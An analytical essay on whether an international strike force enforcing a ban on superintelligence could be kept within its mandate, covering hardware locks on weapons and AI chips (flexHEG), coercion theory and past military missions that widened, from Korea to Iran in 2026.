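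The essay, published in Scientific American, describes two ways to limit where or when a weapon works. A satellite positioning limit could stop an anti-aircraft missile from working outside Syria, for example. A weapon could also have an expiry date, after which it would work only if a satellite sent it a coded renewal. American nuclear weapons already have locks that require codes, and drones already take orders over long distances. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worried that an enemy might hack these controls, and that governments might sell more weapons because they trusted them. If thieves then learned to get round the controls, the world would be worse off than before.

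A positioning limit is hard to apply to an enforcement force because nobody knows in advance where the hidden sites will be. If the permitted area covers every country, the limit restricts nothing. If the area is left empty until a violation comes to light, somebody has to enter the coordinates before each strike. The lock can check that the coordinates carry a valid signature, but not whether they belong to a laboratory or a palace.

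Whoever signs the coordinates controls the force. Zittrain suggested that the weapon's owner, its supplier or the UN Security Council could hold the switch, and the same missiles would make a very different force under each. Any such lock would help against capture but not against mandate drift. Requiring several parties to approve each strike would spread control, but those parties would still choose the targets.

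A weapon might one day be able to recognise forbidden targets. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider training AI-controlled drones to take no part in offensive actions, which they count among their most speculative ideas. They point out that a chip could hardly detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Even if recognition worked perfectly, somebody would have to decide what the drone should recognise, and could change that in the next software update.

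There seem to be two ways to build a purpose into a strike force. Designers can give up range, which makes this mandate impossible to carry out, or they can give a person or council control of the target list, in which case the purpose depends on whoever has that control.

### Limiting the chip instead

A restriction is more likely to work if it is built into the forbidden thing itself, which for AI means the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for this called flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

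Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller chip, called a guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions ranging from new hardware to retrofits and changes to existing firmware, the software built into a device.

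In the mildest version, the processor only produces evidence. The owner could prove, for example, that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else about it. In the stronger version, the processor also enforces rules, blocking any training run above a set size unless the model passes safety checks. The rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a small group of major states would all have to sign new ones before they could be installed.

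Zittrain's expiry dates and location limits reappear in the guarantee processor, but its reach can be much narrower than a bomber's. A bomber can destroy a power station as easily as a data centre, whereas the guarantee processor can only affect computations on the chip beside it, so it can't damage a bunker or even a computer with ordinary chips. At worst, someone could use the whole system to stop a great many AI chips from working. This would be very serious for a country whose hospitals or army relied on them, but, unlike a bombing, it would not kill the people in the building.

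Another advantage is that designers could guarantee a minimum of permitted use. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips should always allow small computations, whatever rules states adopt later, and compare this to a bill of rights, though they expect it to be very difficult in early versions. No one can build an equivalent guarantee into a bomber, such as bombs that never work on hospitals. Petrie and colleagues argue that the milder, evidence-only version would give states no new coercive power.

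The papers acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse" and describe several ways it could happen. For example, suppose rule changes require seven votes out of ten, and one major state has three. The others could outvote it and slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state, perhaps to make it share its technology. The state could block the change if it had four votes.

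Giving every major state a veto prevents this but makes blackmail possible. Because the rules expire, a state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign any update, and could demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules instead. But if there are only three signatories, two could then threaten the third. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep the old ones running in some of its own data centres.

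They worry more about a state that finds a way to break the rules on its own chips and then vetoes every change. Its rivals would still be bound by the rules and might take drastic action to stop it. Within countries, governments could require a licence for each device and refuse one to people they disliked. A regional lock would be harder to abuse, because the chip would only have to prove that it was near an approved server, and the server's owner could not pick out individual devices.

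A force with a locked target list poses similar dangers, because in both cases a few signatories decide what the force may do. But the locked force could do less damage if they decided badly. That difference would shrink as countries came to depend on AI, since stopping a country's chips would then stop more of its economy.

FlexHEG also could not replace a strike force entirely. Petrie and colleagues expect it to govern only the largest AI projects, because some ordinary chips will always escape control. It can't detect intent either, because a program that searches software for weaknesses runs the same way whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. And a state could make unprotected chips in a secret factory or collect old ones in a hidden data centre, which would bring back the problem of hidden sites.

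It might still make that problem rarer. Most would-be violators would have to defeat the enclosures on thousands of chips or find chips without them. A state that can make its own chips could leave the system by producing ordinary ones again, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen slowly enough for others to react. When they wrote in April 2025, no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

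## How much power over other matters does the ability to destroy give?

Probably the strongest objection to calling a strike-anywhere force a general instrument of power is that its controllers might gain little influence from it. This could be true even if the force can hit almost anything fixed, as its critics fear. A force that can bomb every power station in a country still can't change that country's tariffs, because only the government can do that, and it may refuse.

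### The power to hurt

*The Diplomacy of Violence* (Schelling, 1966) gives the standard account of how destruction becomes influence. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes, blocks or destroys something whether or not the other side agrees, while coercion uses the threat of pain to make the other side give something up. Bombing a centrifuge hall is brute force, but threatening to bomb the power grid unless the government closes the hall is coercion. The same threat could also be used to make the government lease out a port.

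Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation. "By force alone we cannot even lead a horse to water," Schelling wrote, because we would have to drag it. But a threat of pain could in principle make the victim do anything they are able to do, including sign a treaty or make a payment. Schelling therefore thought the power to hurt was potentially more versatile than the power to seize or destroy.

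The ability to destroy also works best when it is not used. Schelling pointed out that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet it was violence that made the Danes submit. An enforcement force could likewise have great influence over other governments for decades without making an improper strike, so anyone who judged it by its bombing record would find nothing wrong.

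But the threatened harm has to be severe enough to make the enemy give in. Schelling judged that conventional bombing could not force a surrender in Europe in either world war, at least not in a tolerable time. Germany's V-2 rocket could reach Britain, but Germany had no payload destructive enough to make it worthwhile. Nuclear weapons changed this by letting a country do enormous harm to an enemy without first defeating its army.

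A strike-anywhere force with conventional weapons would be somewhere in between. Like a nuclear power, it could hit the centre of a country without first beating its army, but it would do far less damage. Accurate bombs on a few electrical substations might make up part of the difference.

Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) is about how such a force would relate to industrial powers that had given up their nuclear weapons. He begins by warning against expecting an ideal strategy, since strategists already had trouble finding one for any of the existing great powers. He also leaves the command arrangements open. A distrustful political authority might even appoint several generals to take charge on alternate days, as Schelling says the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

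According to the article, political sensitivities prevented NATO from acknowledging certain contingencies and planning for them. An international force would probably have a worse version of this problem, because it might have to strike its own members. Its planners would have to keep quiet about the cases on which those members most wanted reassurance.

### Does force work like money?

Fungibility is how far power held for one purpose can be used for another. Money is highly fungible, because a fisherman can sell a fish and spend the money on a haircut. Art argues in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) that military force can also be used on many issues. David Baldwin, another American political scientist, disputed this in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art replied in the same issue of the journal *Security Studies* with *Force and fungibility reconsidered*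 (1999).

David Baldwin argues that power always has a scope, the matters it covers, and a domain, the people it covers. A state that can close a strait may have great power over its neighbours' shipping and none over what their schools teach. Calling that state "powerful" tells us very little unless we also say over whom and in what matters.

If Art is right, governments within reach of an enforcement force should become more accommodating on many subjects, even if nobody mentions bombs. For example, they might hesitate to expel a company based in one of the countries that control the force. Those countries could also link issues openly by offering to overlook a doubtful laboratory in return for a trade deal. If David Baldwin is right, the force could be excellent at stopping large construction projects but useless for changing an exchange rate, because nobody would believe a threat to bomb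 a capital over one.

The same bomb may work on a laboratory and a palace, but a threat to destroy the laboratory under a treaty is much easier to believe than a threat to destroy the palace over fishing rights. The ability to strike therefore carries over almost completely from one target to another, but only some of the credibility does. *Contra Schelling* argues that coercion by leading powers has lost much of its effect anyway, because countries now depend on one another in many overlapping ways.

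### What threats have achieved

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the best-known study of coercion from the air, Robert Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that bombing works when it defeats the enemy's military strategy, so that fighting on looks hopeless. Attacks on the enemy's economy, people or leaders seldom produced concessions. In 2001 Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested similar ideas statistically on 53 such attempts at coercion between 1917 and 1999. They found that success was more likely when the target's armed forces were vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference.

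These results suggest that a force would struggle to rule by bombing power stations. They also suggest that a strike force would be more coercive in partnership with an army. If a neighbour is ready to invade, a force that can destroy the defender's bridges and headquarters can make resistance hopeless, but without the threat of invasion the defender has no military strategy for it to ruin.

Bombing campaigns are a late stage of coercion, though, and Schelling's argument is mainly about threats. Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, collected 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it did not (*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, 2011). He counted a threat as successful only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand.

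| Threats | Number | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Nuclear challenger, non-nuclear target | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger also mobilised troops or held manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger made no such show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

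The challengers that spent more than their targets succeeded less often than those that spent less, and those with a nuclear advantage succeeded even less often. Of the six successful threats by a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one, only the Soviet threat to France during the Suez crisis of 1956 plausibly invoked nuclear weapons.

Sechser says these simple comparisons do not control for other differences between the cases. By contrast, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found in 2009 that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often. A state can win a crisis by resisting another state's demand, which may explain some of the difference in results. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann maintained the sceptical view in "Nuclear Weapons Are (Still) Poor Instruments of Blackmail", a 2014 reply to a critic.

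The low success rates are weaker evidence against the power to hurt than they look. Sechser left out implied demands to be sure that both sides understood what the challenger wanted. His data therefore omit governments that give way because they can guess what will happen otherwise. This kind of influence would be the hardest to see in an enforcement force. Even a 36% success rate matters, because few governments would feel safe beside a neighbour whose threats worked that often, especially as the neighbour could still attack when a threat failed.

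The data also show that states have tried to use force for a wide range of purposes. About 59% of the episodes involved territory, and 47% involved policies, a category that includes tariffs, the treatment of ethnic groups and the admission of weapons inspectors. This supports Art's view of what states attempt to get by force, though not necessarily his view of what they obtain.

### Why strong states ask for too much

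These failures may occur partly because strong states demand more. In autumn 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to give up islands, a naval base and land near Leningrad. Finland made counteroffers, but Stalin was confident of winning a war and moved little from his original demands. Finland refused, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviets, although the Soviet Union gained more territory than it had first demanded. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses the case to introduce a model in which a coercer makes one demand and the target either accepts it or fights.

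For example, suppose the two sides dispute something worth 100, which the target owns. In a war, each side would have an even chance of winning all of it. The war would also cause the target other losses worth between 0 and 40, and the coercer knows only that every amount in that range is equally likely. To avoid the war, the target will give up as much as 50 for the even chance of losing 100, plus the value of its other losses.

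If war would cost the coercer 20, its best demand is 60. The target refuses that demand if war would cost it less than 10, which happens 25% of the time. If better weapons cut the coercer's cost to 4, its best demand rises to 68, and the target refuses 45% of the time.

The stronger coercer fails more often because it can take more risks. But its average gain, after allowing for the wars, rises from 52.5 to about 58, and the target's average result gets worse. A coercer's success rate can therefore fall while its power grows. This matters for a strike force because aircraft that can bomb from a distance with few losses would make war less harmful to whoever controlled them.

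### Goliath's curse

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that threats can also fail because targets worry about their reputation. Suppose the controllers of an enforcement force go beyond their mandate and tell a government to cancel a port contract. The government would lose 10 by obeying and 30 from the threatened strike. If this were the only demand it would ever face, it should obey.

But obeying shows the controllers that threats work. Suppose they would then make a second demand, and that the government would lose 25 by meeting it. The government would give in again, since it would lose 30 by refusing, and would lose 35 in total. If refusing the first demand would mean losing 30 but would persuade the controllers to leave it alone, the government does better to refuse.

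Whether the government obeys depends on how likely the second demand is. If the chance is *q*, the government loses 10 + 25*q* on average by obeying, which is less than 30 as long as *q* is below 80%. A weak state that could barely manage one strike might have a *q* of 20% and get its way, while a strong state that could strike every year might have a *q* of 90% and fail. The strong state could still succeed by first asking for something smaller, which the government would lose less than 5 by granting. But it would have to know how much the government feared later demands, and governments have reasons to hide or exaggerate this.

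A standing enforcement force would have difficulty avoiding the curse, because it keeps reserves for repeated strikes and is meant to last as long as the ban. Every government would know that the force could come back.

A government's fear that giving in will lead to further demands provides some protection against misuse of the force, but not much. A government that refuses an improper demand for this reason may still suffer the strike, and the same fear gives it reason to refuse a lawful demand.

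### When nobody believes the mandate

Schelling saw that a threat also needs a promise. The victim has to believe that it will be hurt if it refuses and spared if it complies. Assurance is a believable promise to spare a victim that complies. It was weak in May 2017, when the WannaCry virus locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded a few hundred dollars for each. The threat was real, but victims had little reason to think that paying would get their files back. After a week only 300 had paid, according to Pauly's *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to a book on coercion.

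Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, argues that what a coercer does to make its threats more believable tends to make its promises less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma in *When Do Threats Work?* (2025), and suggests three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may be making several demands, and may punish the target for those it has not met. Another state may attack regardless of what the coercer decides. Or the target's concession may reveal something that leads the coercer to demand more.

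Suppose a government faces a lawful demand to give up a forbidden plant that is worth 10 to it, and it would lose 30 in a strike. It thinks it has an 80% chance of being hit if it keeps the plant, and a 30% chance even if it gives the plant up. Its expected loss is 24 if it keeps the plant. If it gives the plant up, it loses 10 plus an expected 9 from strikes, or 19 in total, so it complies.

Now suppose the force buys more bombers, moves them closer and shortens its approval procedure. The chance of a strike rises to 90% if the government keeps the plant and to 60% if it gives the plant up. The government's expected loss is now 27 if it keeps the plant and 28 if it gives it up, so it stops complying even though the threat has become more believable.

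Pauly used documents and interviews to study four governments that faced pressure over nuclear weapons. South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its programme but admitted only what it thought others already knew. Saddam Hussein came to believe that sanctions would never end, and told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

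Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after American and British officials spent months trying to convince Muammar Gaddafi that they would not disarm the country and attack it anyway. They excluded people who might have spoiled the deal, and showed the Libyans intelligence they already had, so that admitting to the programme would reveal less. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow Gaddafi. Despite this history, Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015, but American negotiators had to separate the nuclear issue from their complaints about its missiles and foreign policy.

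These cases suggest that assurance often determines whether a threat works, though some threats have had an effect without it. In 2003, just after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran cut back its nuclear weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it. The effect was only partial, since the programme moved underground and into activities Iran could more easily deny. Pauly accepts that targets will take a bigger risk on a doubtful promise when the threatened punishment is more severe.

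*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* reaches a similar conclusion about power, and argues that a strong state needs a reputation for restraint before others will trust its promises. A new enforcement force would have no reputation at all. The paper's evidence is a survey experiment in which American citizens considered an imaginary dispute with China, so it shows how the public reasons, and leaders may reason differently.

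Inspections would suffer first. A government asked to open a suspicious tunnel may have nothing forbidden inside, but the visit could show outsiders where its air defences and command posts are. This is an embarrassment if the government trusts the mandate, but if it thinks the force might one day attack those places, the inspection helps a future enemy choose targets. Innocent governments would then refuse visits for the same reasons as guilty ones, and inspectors could infer much less from a refusal.

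A strike-anywhere force that could be used outside its mandate would do its own job less well if the governments it threatened doubted its controllers' honesty, even wrongly. Its supporters therefore have a selfish reason to care whether it could be misused.

### Four uses of a strike force

How general the force's power is depends on what its controllers want. The case for calling it general is strongest if they simply want to destroy something. A faction that wants a rival country's port out of action does not have to persuade anyone, so it can succeed even if threats fail. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies drove its army out the next year. An enforcement force could not do that alone, because it couldn't hold ground. But it could wreck most fixed installations in a country without nuclear weapons, so it is fair to call its power general when the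 aim is destruction.

Killing leaders is less certain. A force built to reach a buried laboratory could probably reach a ruler's bunker, if it knew that the ruler was inside. Reader Supported News' *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible, His Promises Are Not* reports that American and Israeli strikes in the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran killed the officials whom Iran would have needed to finalise a deal. A force can therefore kill senior people at the start of a war, but this can defeat the purpose if the attacker wants an agreement that only those people could make. That would not matter to a faction that only wanted a rival dead, but a faction that wanted a friendlier successor could not ensure one by bombing.

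The evidence is most divided on whether the ability to destroy can extract concessions. President Trump predicted that the 2026 war would last four to five weeks, but after six months *Six Months Into the Iran War* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) described its end as "nowhere in sight". Iran could still do damage. Byman's *Iran's Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* notes that limited disruption of shipping in the strait was enough to impose costs on world energy markets. Lin-Greenberg's *The ambiguity spiral in Iran* (2026) partly blames Washington's shifting statements of its aims, which made it hard for Iran to know what would end the attacks.

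Small Wars Journal's *Iran in the Box* (2026), written a month into the war, argued that the same campaign's attacks on missiles, air defences, leaders and economic assets seemed designed to create lasting leverage over Iran rather than to bring its government down at once. That may still prove right, but another essay in the journal identifies four coercive failures and stresses that pain creates leverage only if the victim believes that complying will stop it.

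The war is also an imperfect comparison, because Iran is a large country that has prepared for decades to resist the United States. A small state with one port and one power station might give way much sooner. Minor concessions, such as a vote at the United Nations or a contract for a favoured company, should be the easiest to obtain, because a government is unlikely to risk its only power station over one contract unless it expects many more demands. The force could probably extract concessions on many matters, though not reliably, and would have the most power over small countries and on minor matters.

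The claim is weakest when applied to governing a population. The nearest historical example is British air policing in the 1920s and 1930s, when aircraft bombed tribes in Arabia to make them submit. Lord Portal, a senior air force officer who described the method in a lecture that Schelling cites, insisted that a tribe must have an alternative to being bombed, and that the British must explain it "in the clearest possible terms". Air policing could stop a raid or punish a tribe for breaking the law, but it could not run a school, settle a quarrel over a well or find out who had organised the raid.

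To govern a country, the force's controllers would need police, officials and informants on the ground. They would have to send their own or find a local government willing to supply them. Working with a local government is the greater danger, because a ruler who already has police may lack only the means to destroy armed opponents in the mountains, and the force could provide it.

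## Do limited military missions stay limited?

Governments have often sent forces abroad with a limited stated task and the means to do much more. Those forces' later actions are some evidence of how an enforcement force might behave.

The famous cases are poor evidence of how often limited missions widen. They are famous largely because they widened, and historians have less to debate about missions that stayed limited. Nearly all the famous cases also involved national forces rather than an international one. But they do show how missions widen and who decides to widen them.

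### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The UN Security Council told it to withdraw behind the 38th parallel, the line between the two states, and it refused. In Resolution 83, the UN Security Council (1950) then recommended that members help the South to "repel the armed attack and to restore international peace and security in the area." Repelling the attack would end at the parallel, but restoring peace and security had no stated boundary because the Council did not define "the area."

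The United States commanded the UN force, and in July a reporter asked President Truman whether it would go north of the parallel. "I will make that decision when it becomes necessary to do it," Truman said, according to a note to a telegram from his secretary of state, Acheson (1950). But that month the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, told two visiting American generals that he meant to destroy the North Korean army and might need to occupy the whole country, according to Korean War Online's *Crossing the Parallel*, a copy of a chapter from the US Army's official history.

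In *NSC 81*, a draft policy paper circulated by Lay (1950), the National Security Council staff found a clear legal basis for crossing the 38th parallel to make the North Koreans withdraw. They considered fighting on to unify Korea "not clearly authorized" and wanted UN approval first.

MacArthur's landing at Inchon on 15 September routed the North Koreans. On 27 September the Joint Chiefs ordered him to destroy their army and allowed him to cross the 38th parallel to do it, provided that no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered the North or threatened to. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *U.N. FORCES MAY GO BEYOND THE 38th PARALLEL* (1950), an American spokesman said that MacArthur was already under UN instructions to restore peace in the "area" of Korea, not only in the South, and that UN aircraft and ships had been in action above the parallel for some time.

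George Marshall, the defence secretary, was alarmed to hear that one of MacArthur's generals planned to halt at the 38th parallel, apparently to wait for permission, because other UN members evidently did not want to have to vote on the crossing. Marshall told MacArthur to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically". MacArthur answered that he regarded all of Korea as open to his forces unless the enemy surrendered.

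On 7 October 1950 the UN General Assembly voted 47 to 5, with 7 abstentions, to adopt *The problem of the independence of Korea*, a resolution backing steps towards a unified Korea. South Korean troops had already been north of the 38th parallel for about a week, and the main American advance followed within days.

The Marshall Foundation (2017) judges that MacArthur's drive north exceeded his UN authority, which seems about half right. The first crossing rested on a generous reading of one word, but most UN members had endorsed the wider aim by the time most of the American force crossed. This was mandate drift, and the lawful controllers agreed to nearly every step. It came closest to capture on 24 October, when MacArthur lifted a restriction that kept all but Korean troops away from the Chinese and Soviet borders. The Joint Chiefs questioned this but let it stand.

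China had publicly warned the Americans earlier that month. Between 14 October and 1 November, about 80,000 Chinese troops crossed into Korea, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, and they drove the UN force back south. Korean War Online also records that by February 1951 Acheson was arguing that nobody was obliged to unify Korea by force and that the Assembly's resolution had only permitted it. The mandate had shrunk again, with its wording unchanged, because the Chinese army had made the wider aim too difficult.

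### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Forty years later, in November 1990, the Security Council used the same phrase in Resolution 678, which authorised states to use all necessary means to get Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore international peace and security "in the area". President George H. W. Bush could have read the phrase as Truman's officials had, but he stopped the ground war after 100 hours, once Iraq's army had left Kuwait.

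The aircraft stayed, though, and new tasks accumulated. In April 1991 the Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, under inspection. In a separate resolution it condemned Iraq's repression of its civilians but did not authorise force to stop it. The United States, Britain and France nevertheless cited that resolution when they imposed a no-fly zone on Iraqi aircraft in the north, and in August 1992 they imposed another in the south. In 1996, after Iraqi troops attacked a Kurdish city in the north, the United States extended the *southern* zone almost to the suburbs of Baghdad.

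In December 1998, after the chief UN weapons inspector reported that Iraq was obstructing his teams, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. They argued that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire had revived the Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force. Russia and China rejected this argument, and the Council never voted on it. President Clinton described the mission as an attack on Iraq's weapons programmes and its capacity to threaten its neighbours.

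The targets suggest a wider aim. William Arkin, a military analyst, counted 100 of them in the *Washington Post* the following month. Only 13 were connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Another 35 were part of the air defences, and three were army bases in the south. The remaining 49 were palaces, secret police, guard units and other targets that helped keep the regime in power. Some of those 49 may have been connected with the mandate, since the services that guarded Saddam Hussein also helped to hide his weapons, but that overlap makes it harder to keep a force to its task. American newspapers reported around the same time that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on those services.

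### The American authorisation of 2001

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against those he determined had "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. The White House had asked for broader powers, including one to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States, but Congress refused and deliberately set tighter limits.

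That limit did not hold for long. Government lawyers argued that the authorisation also covered "associated forces", groups that had joined the fight alongside al-Qaeda. The phrase is not in the text, but courts largely accepted it in detention cases, and ten years later Congress put it into a detention law. In 2014 the Obama administration applied the authorisation to ISIS, arguing that ISIS had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, although al-Qaeda had publicly disowned ISIS that February. A 2016 Congressional Research Service memorandum counted 37 occasions on which presidents had relied on the authorisation, for action in 14 countries.

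Congress had defined the enemy by its connection to an event and set no geographic limit or end date. A treaty that allowed strikes on anyone who "aids" a forbidden AI project would have much the same weakness, because chip suppliers, power companies and friendly governments all aid a project in some sense.

### Libya, 2011

In March 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's army was approaching Benghazi, the centre of a revolt against him. In Resolution 1973, the Security Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation force of any form. Ten members voted in favour and five, including Russia and China, abstained.

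President Obama said on 28 March that broadening the mission to include regime change would be a mistake. In a joint article in mid-April, he and the British and French leaders, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy, wrote that the mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations to protect civilians for as long as he was in power. Once they had accepted that Gaddafi himself was the threat, protecting civilians became hard to distinguish from defeating him. France dropped weapons to the rebels. In October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing, and rebels caught and killed him.

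A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that the limited intervention in Libya had drifted into regime change. But Gaddafi's army was shelling the besieged city of Misrata, and it is hard to see how NATO could have protected the people there without breaking the army around them. The UN Security Council's ban on an occupation held up better than its broader aim of limiting the mission to protecting civilians. Foreign special forces did help the rebels, but no occupying army arrived.

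The widening also hurt the prospects for later missions. When Russia vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, its ambassador cited what NATO had done with the Libyan one.

### Iran since June 2025

The American raid on Iran in June 2025 seemed at first to stay narrow. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that morning that the mission targeted nuclear sites, was not about regime change and was "most certainly not open ended", according to Iran Watch's transcript. A ceasefire followed within days. But Israel's campaign was already wider, and Hegseth praised its success against Iran's missile launchers.

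On 28 February 2026, American aims and targets went well beyond nuclear sites. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, starting with command posts, the navy, missile sites and intelligence facilities, according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. B-2s again flew from the United States and dropped penetrating bombs on underground facilities, which General Caine did not describe as nuclear. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the opening US and Israeli strikes also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

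The stated aims changed in the first few days. On the first day, President Trump urged Iranians to "take back your country", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump lists 4 'clear' Iran war objectives*, but he soon said that the war was not about regime change, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. On 2 March he gave four objectives: destroying Iran's missiles and its capacity to make them, destroying its navy, keeping it from ever obtaining a nuclear weapon, and ending its support for armed groups abroad. The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) says that these had "remained unchanged" from the start. That is roughly true from 2 March onwards, but in June 2025 there was only one objective. An official told CBS News that the operation would continue until all four were achieved, and it is hard to say when anyone could declare that a country will never get a nuclear weapon.

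Hegseth explained the longer list by saying that Iran had been building missiles and drones as a "conventional shield" for its nuclear ambitions. This is a natural way for a mandate to grow, and a well-meaning international council might reason similarly.

Governments may also widen a mission deliberately before it begins. The Israeli journalist Amit Segal reported that the United States and Israel first planned a campaign against Iran's missiles for around June 2026. The timetable changed after Washington showed interest in a broader effort against the regime, which came up at a meeting on 29 December, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. Negotiations with Iran were continuing in early 2026. If Segal is right, the regime was a target before the talks had failed, but this is one journalist's account.

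The United States later used force to put pressure on the talks. It bombed Iran again in June after Trump warned that Tehran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations, as AP reported in *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). The two governments signed a memorandum that month, but the United States struck again in November, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). By early December the talks had stalled again and the US navy was blockading Iran's ports. The Senate had rejected a war powers resolution by 51 votes to 48, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026).

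Whether this counts as drift is debatable. The United States had no international mandate in June 2025, and Trump gave a fresh order for the second operation. A president who wanted a war with Iran could have started one without the earlier raid. Still, the raid probably made the war easier to choose. It showed that American bombers could enter and leave Iran unharmed, and Hegseth said that the administration had afterwards threatened to hit Iran "far worse" if it rebuilt.

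Whether a strike stays limited also depends on how the target responds. *Rapid Reaction to US-Israeli Joint Strikes on Iran*, from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes an Iranian source who spoke to an analyst shortly before the February attack. The source said Iran would treat any strike as the start of a war to overthrow the regime and would immediately respond disproportionately. A government that thinks this way may turn a limited strike into a large war even if the attacker meant to stop there.

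### How missions widen

Four causes account for most of what happened in these cases. Lawful controllers can reinterpret the text of the mandate, give new tasks to a force that is already there, or use the mandate as a pretext for something they wanted anyway. The fighting can also escalate. Most of the cases had more than one cause, and the entries below are judgements.

| Case | Reinterpretation | New tasks | Pretext | Escalation |
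|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | "Area" read as all of Korea | Unifying the country | Little sign | Strong: the rout after Inchon, then China's entry |
| Iraq | Authorisation of 1990 revived in 1998 | Strong: no-fly zones | Plausible, from the target list | Some clashes in the zones |
| 2001 authorisation | Strong: "associated forces" | New groups and countries | Little sign | Some, as groups spread and split |
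| Libya | Strong: protection read as removing the threat | Helping the rebels | Disputed | Strong, especially around Misrata |
| Iran | No international mandate to reinterpret | Missiles, navy, armed groups | Disputed | Strong after February 2026 |

The mandates that were reinterpreted mainly stated purposes, such as restoring peace or protecting civilians. Drafters could instead list permitted targets, but a list would not cover hidden sites. The mandate of a strike-anywhere force would therefore have to include a general purpose, such as preventing the creation of superintelligence, and a determined lawyer could argue that this covers a chip factory or a power station.

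Governments are tempted to give new tasks to a force that is already in place, because the expensive part, deploying it, is done. Once aircraft were patrolling southern Iraq every week, Washington could extend the no-fly zone at very little extra cost. Whoever controlled a permanent enforcement force would face the same temptation for as long as the force existed.

Pretext is the hardest cause to prove because a government can want a ruler gone and also believe he is about to massacre people. Comparing the targets with the mandate, as Arkin did, is probably a better test than asking about motives, but it usually comes too late to stop anything.

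In several of these cases, the mission expanded partly through open and lawful decisions. The General Assembly voted for a unified Korea, and Congress kept funding the wars that presidents fought under the 2001 authorisation. Some people would say this is how politics should work, though it would probably not reassure a country under attack.

None of the five cases involved a general seizing the force, so mission drift is the better documented danger, at least for states whose armies obey civilians. The cases are much weaker evidence about a new international army with no traditions and no clarity about who controls it.

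### What held the narrow missions back

The European Union's naval mission off Somalia, Operation Atalanta, began in December 2008 to protect food-aid ships and suppress piracy. Its warships could have shelled ports held by al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting Somalia's government, but they stayed out of that war. In 2012 EU governments extended the mission to the Somali coast, with the Somali government's agreement, and that May a helicopter destroyed pirates' boats on a beach. Nobody landed, and no campaign on shore followed. Even this mandate grew later, but the EU expanded it openly and mostly to other police work at sea, such as stopping arms and drug smuggling.

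Several things helped keep the counter-piracy mission limited. Its mandate expired every few years unless all the member governments renewed it, and few of them wanted to fight in Somalia. Piracy also fell sharply after 2011, which left less reason to escalate. Most importantly, the host government had agreed to the mission, whereas a force able to strike any facility is meant for cases where the host government hasn't agreed.

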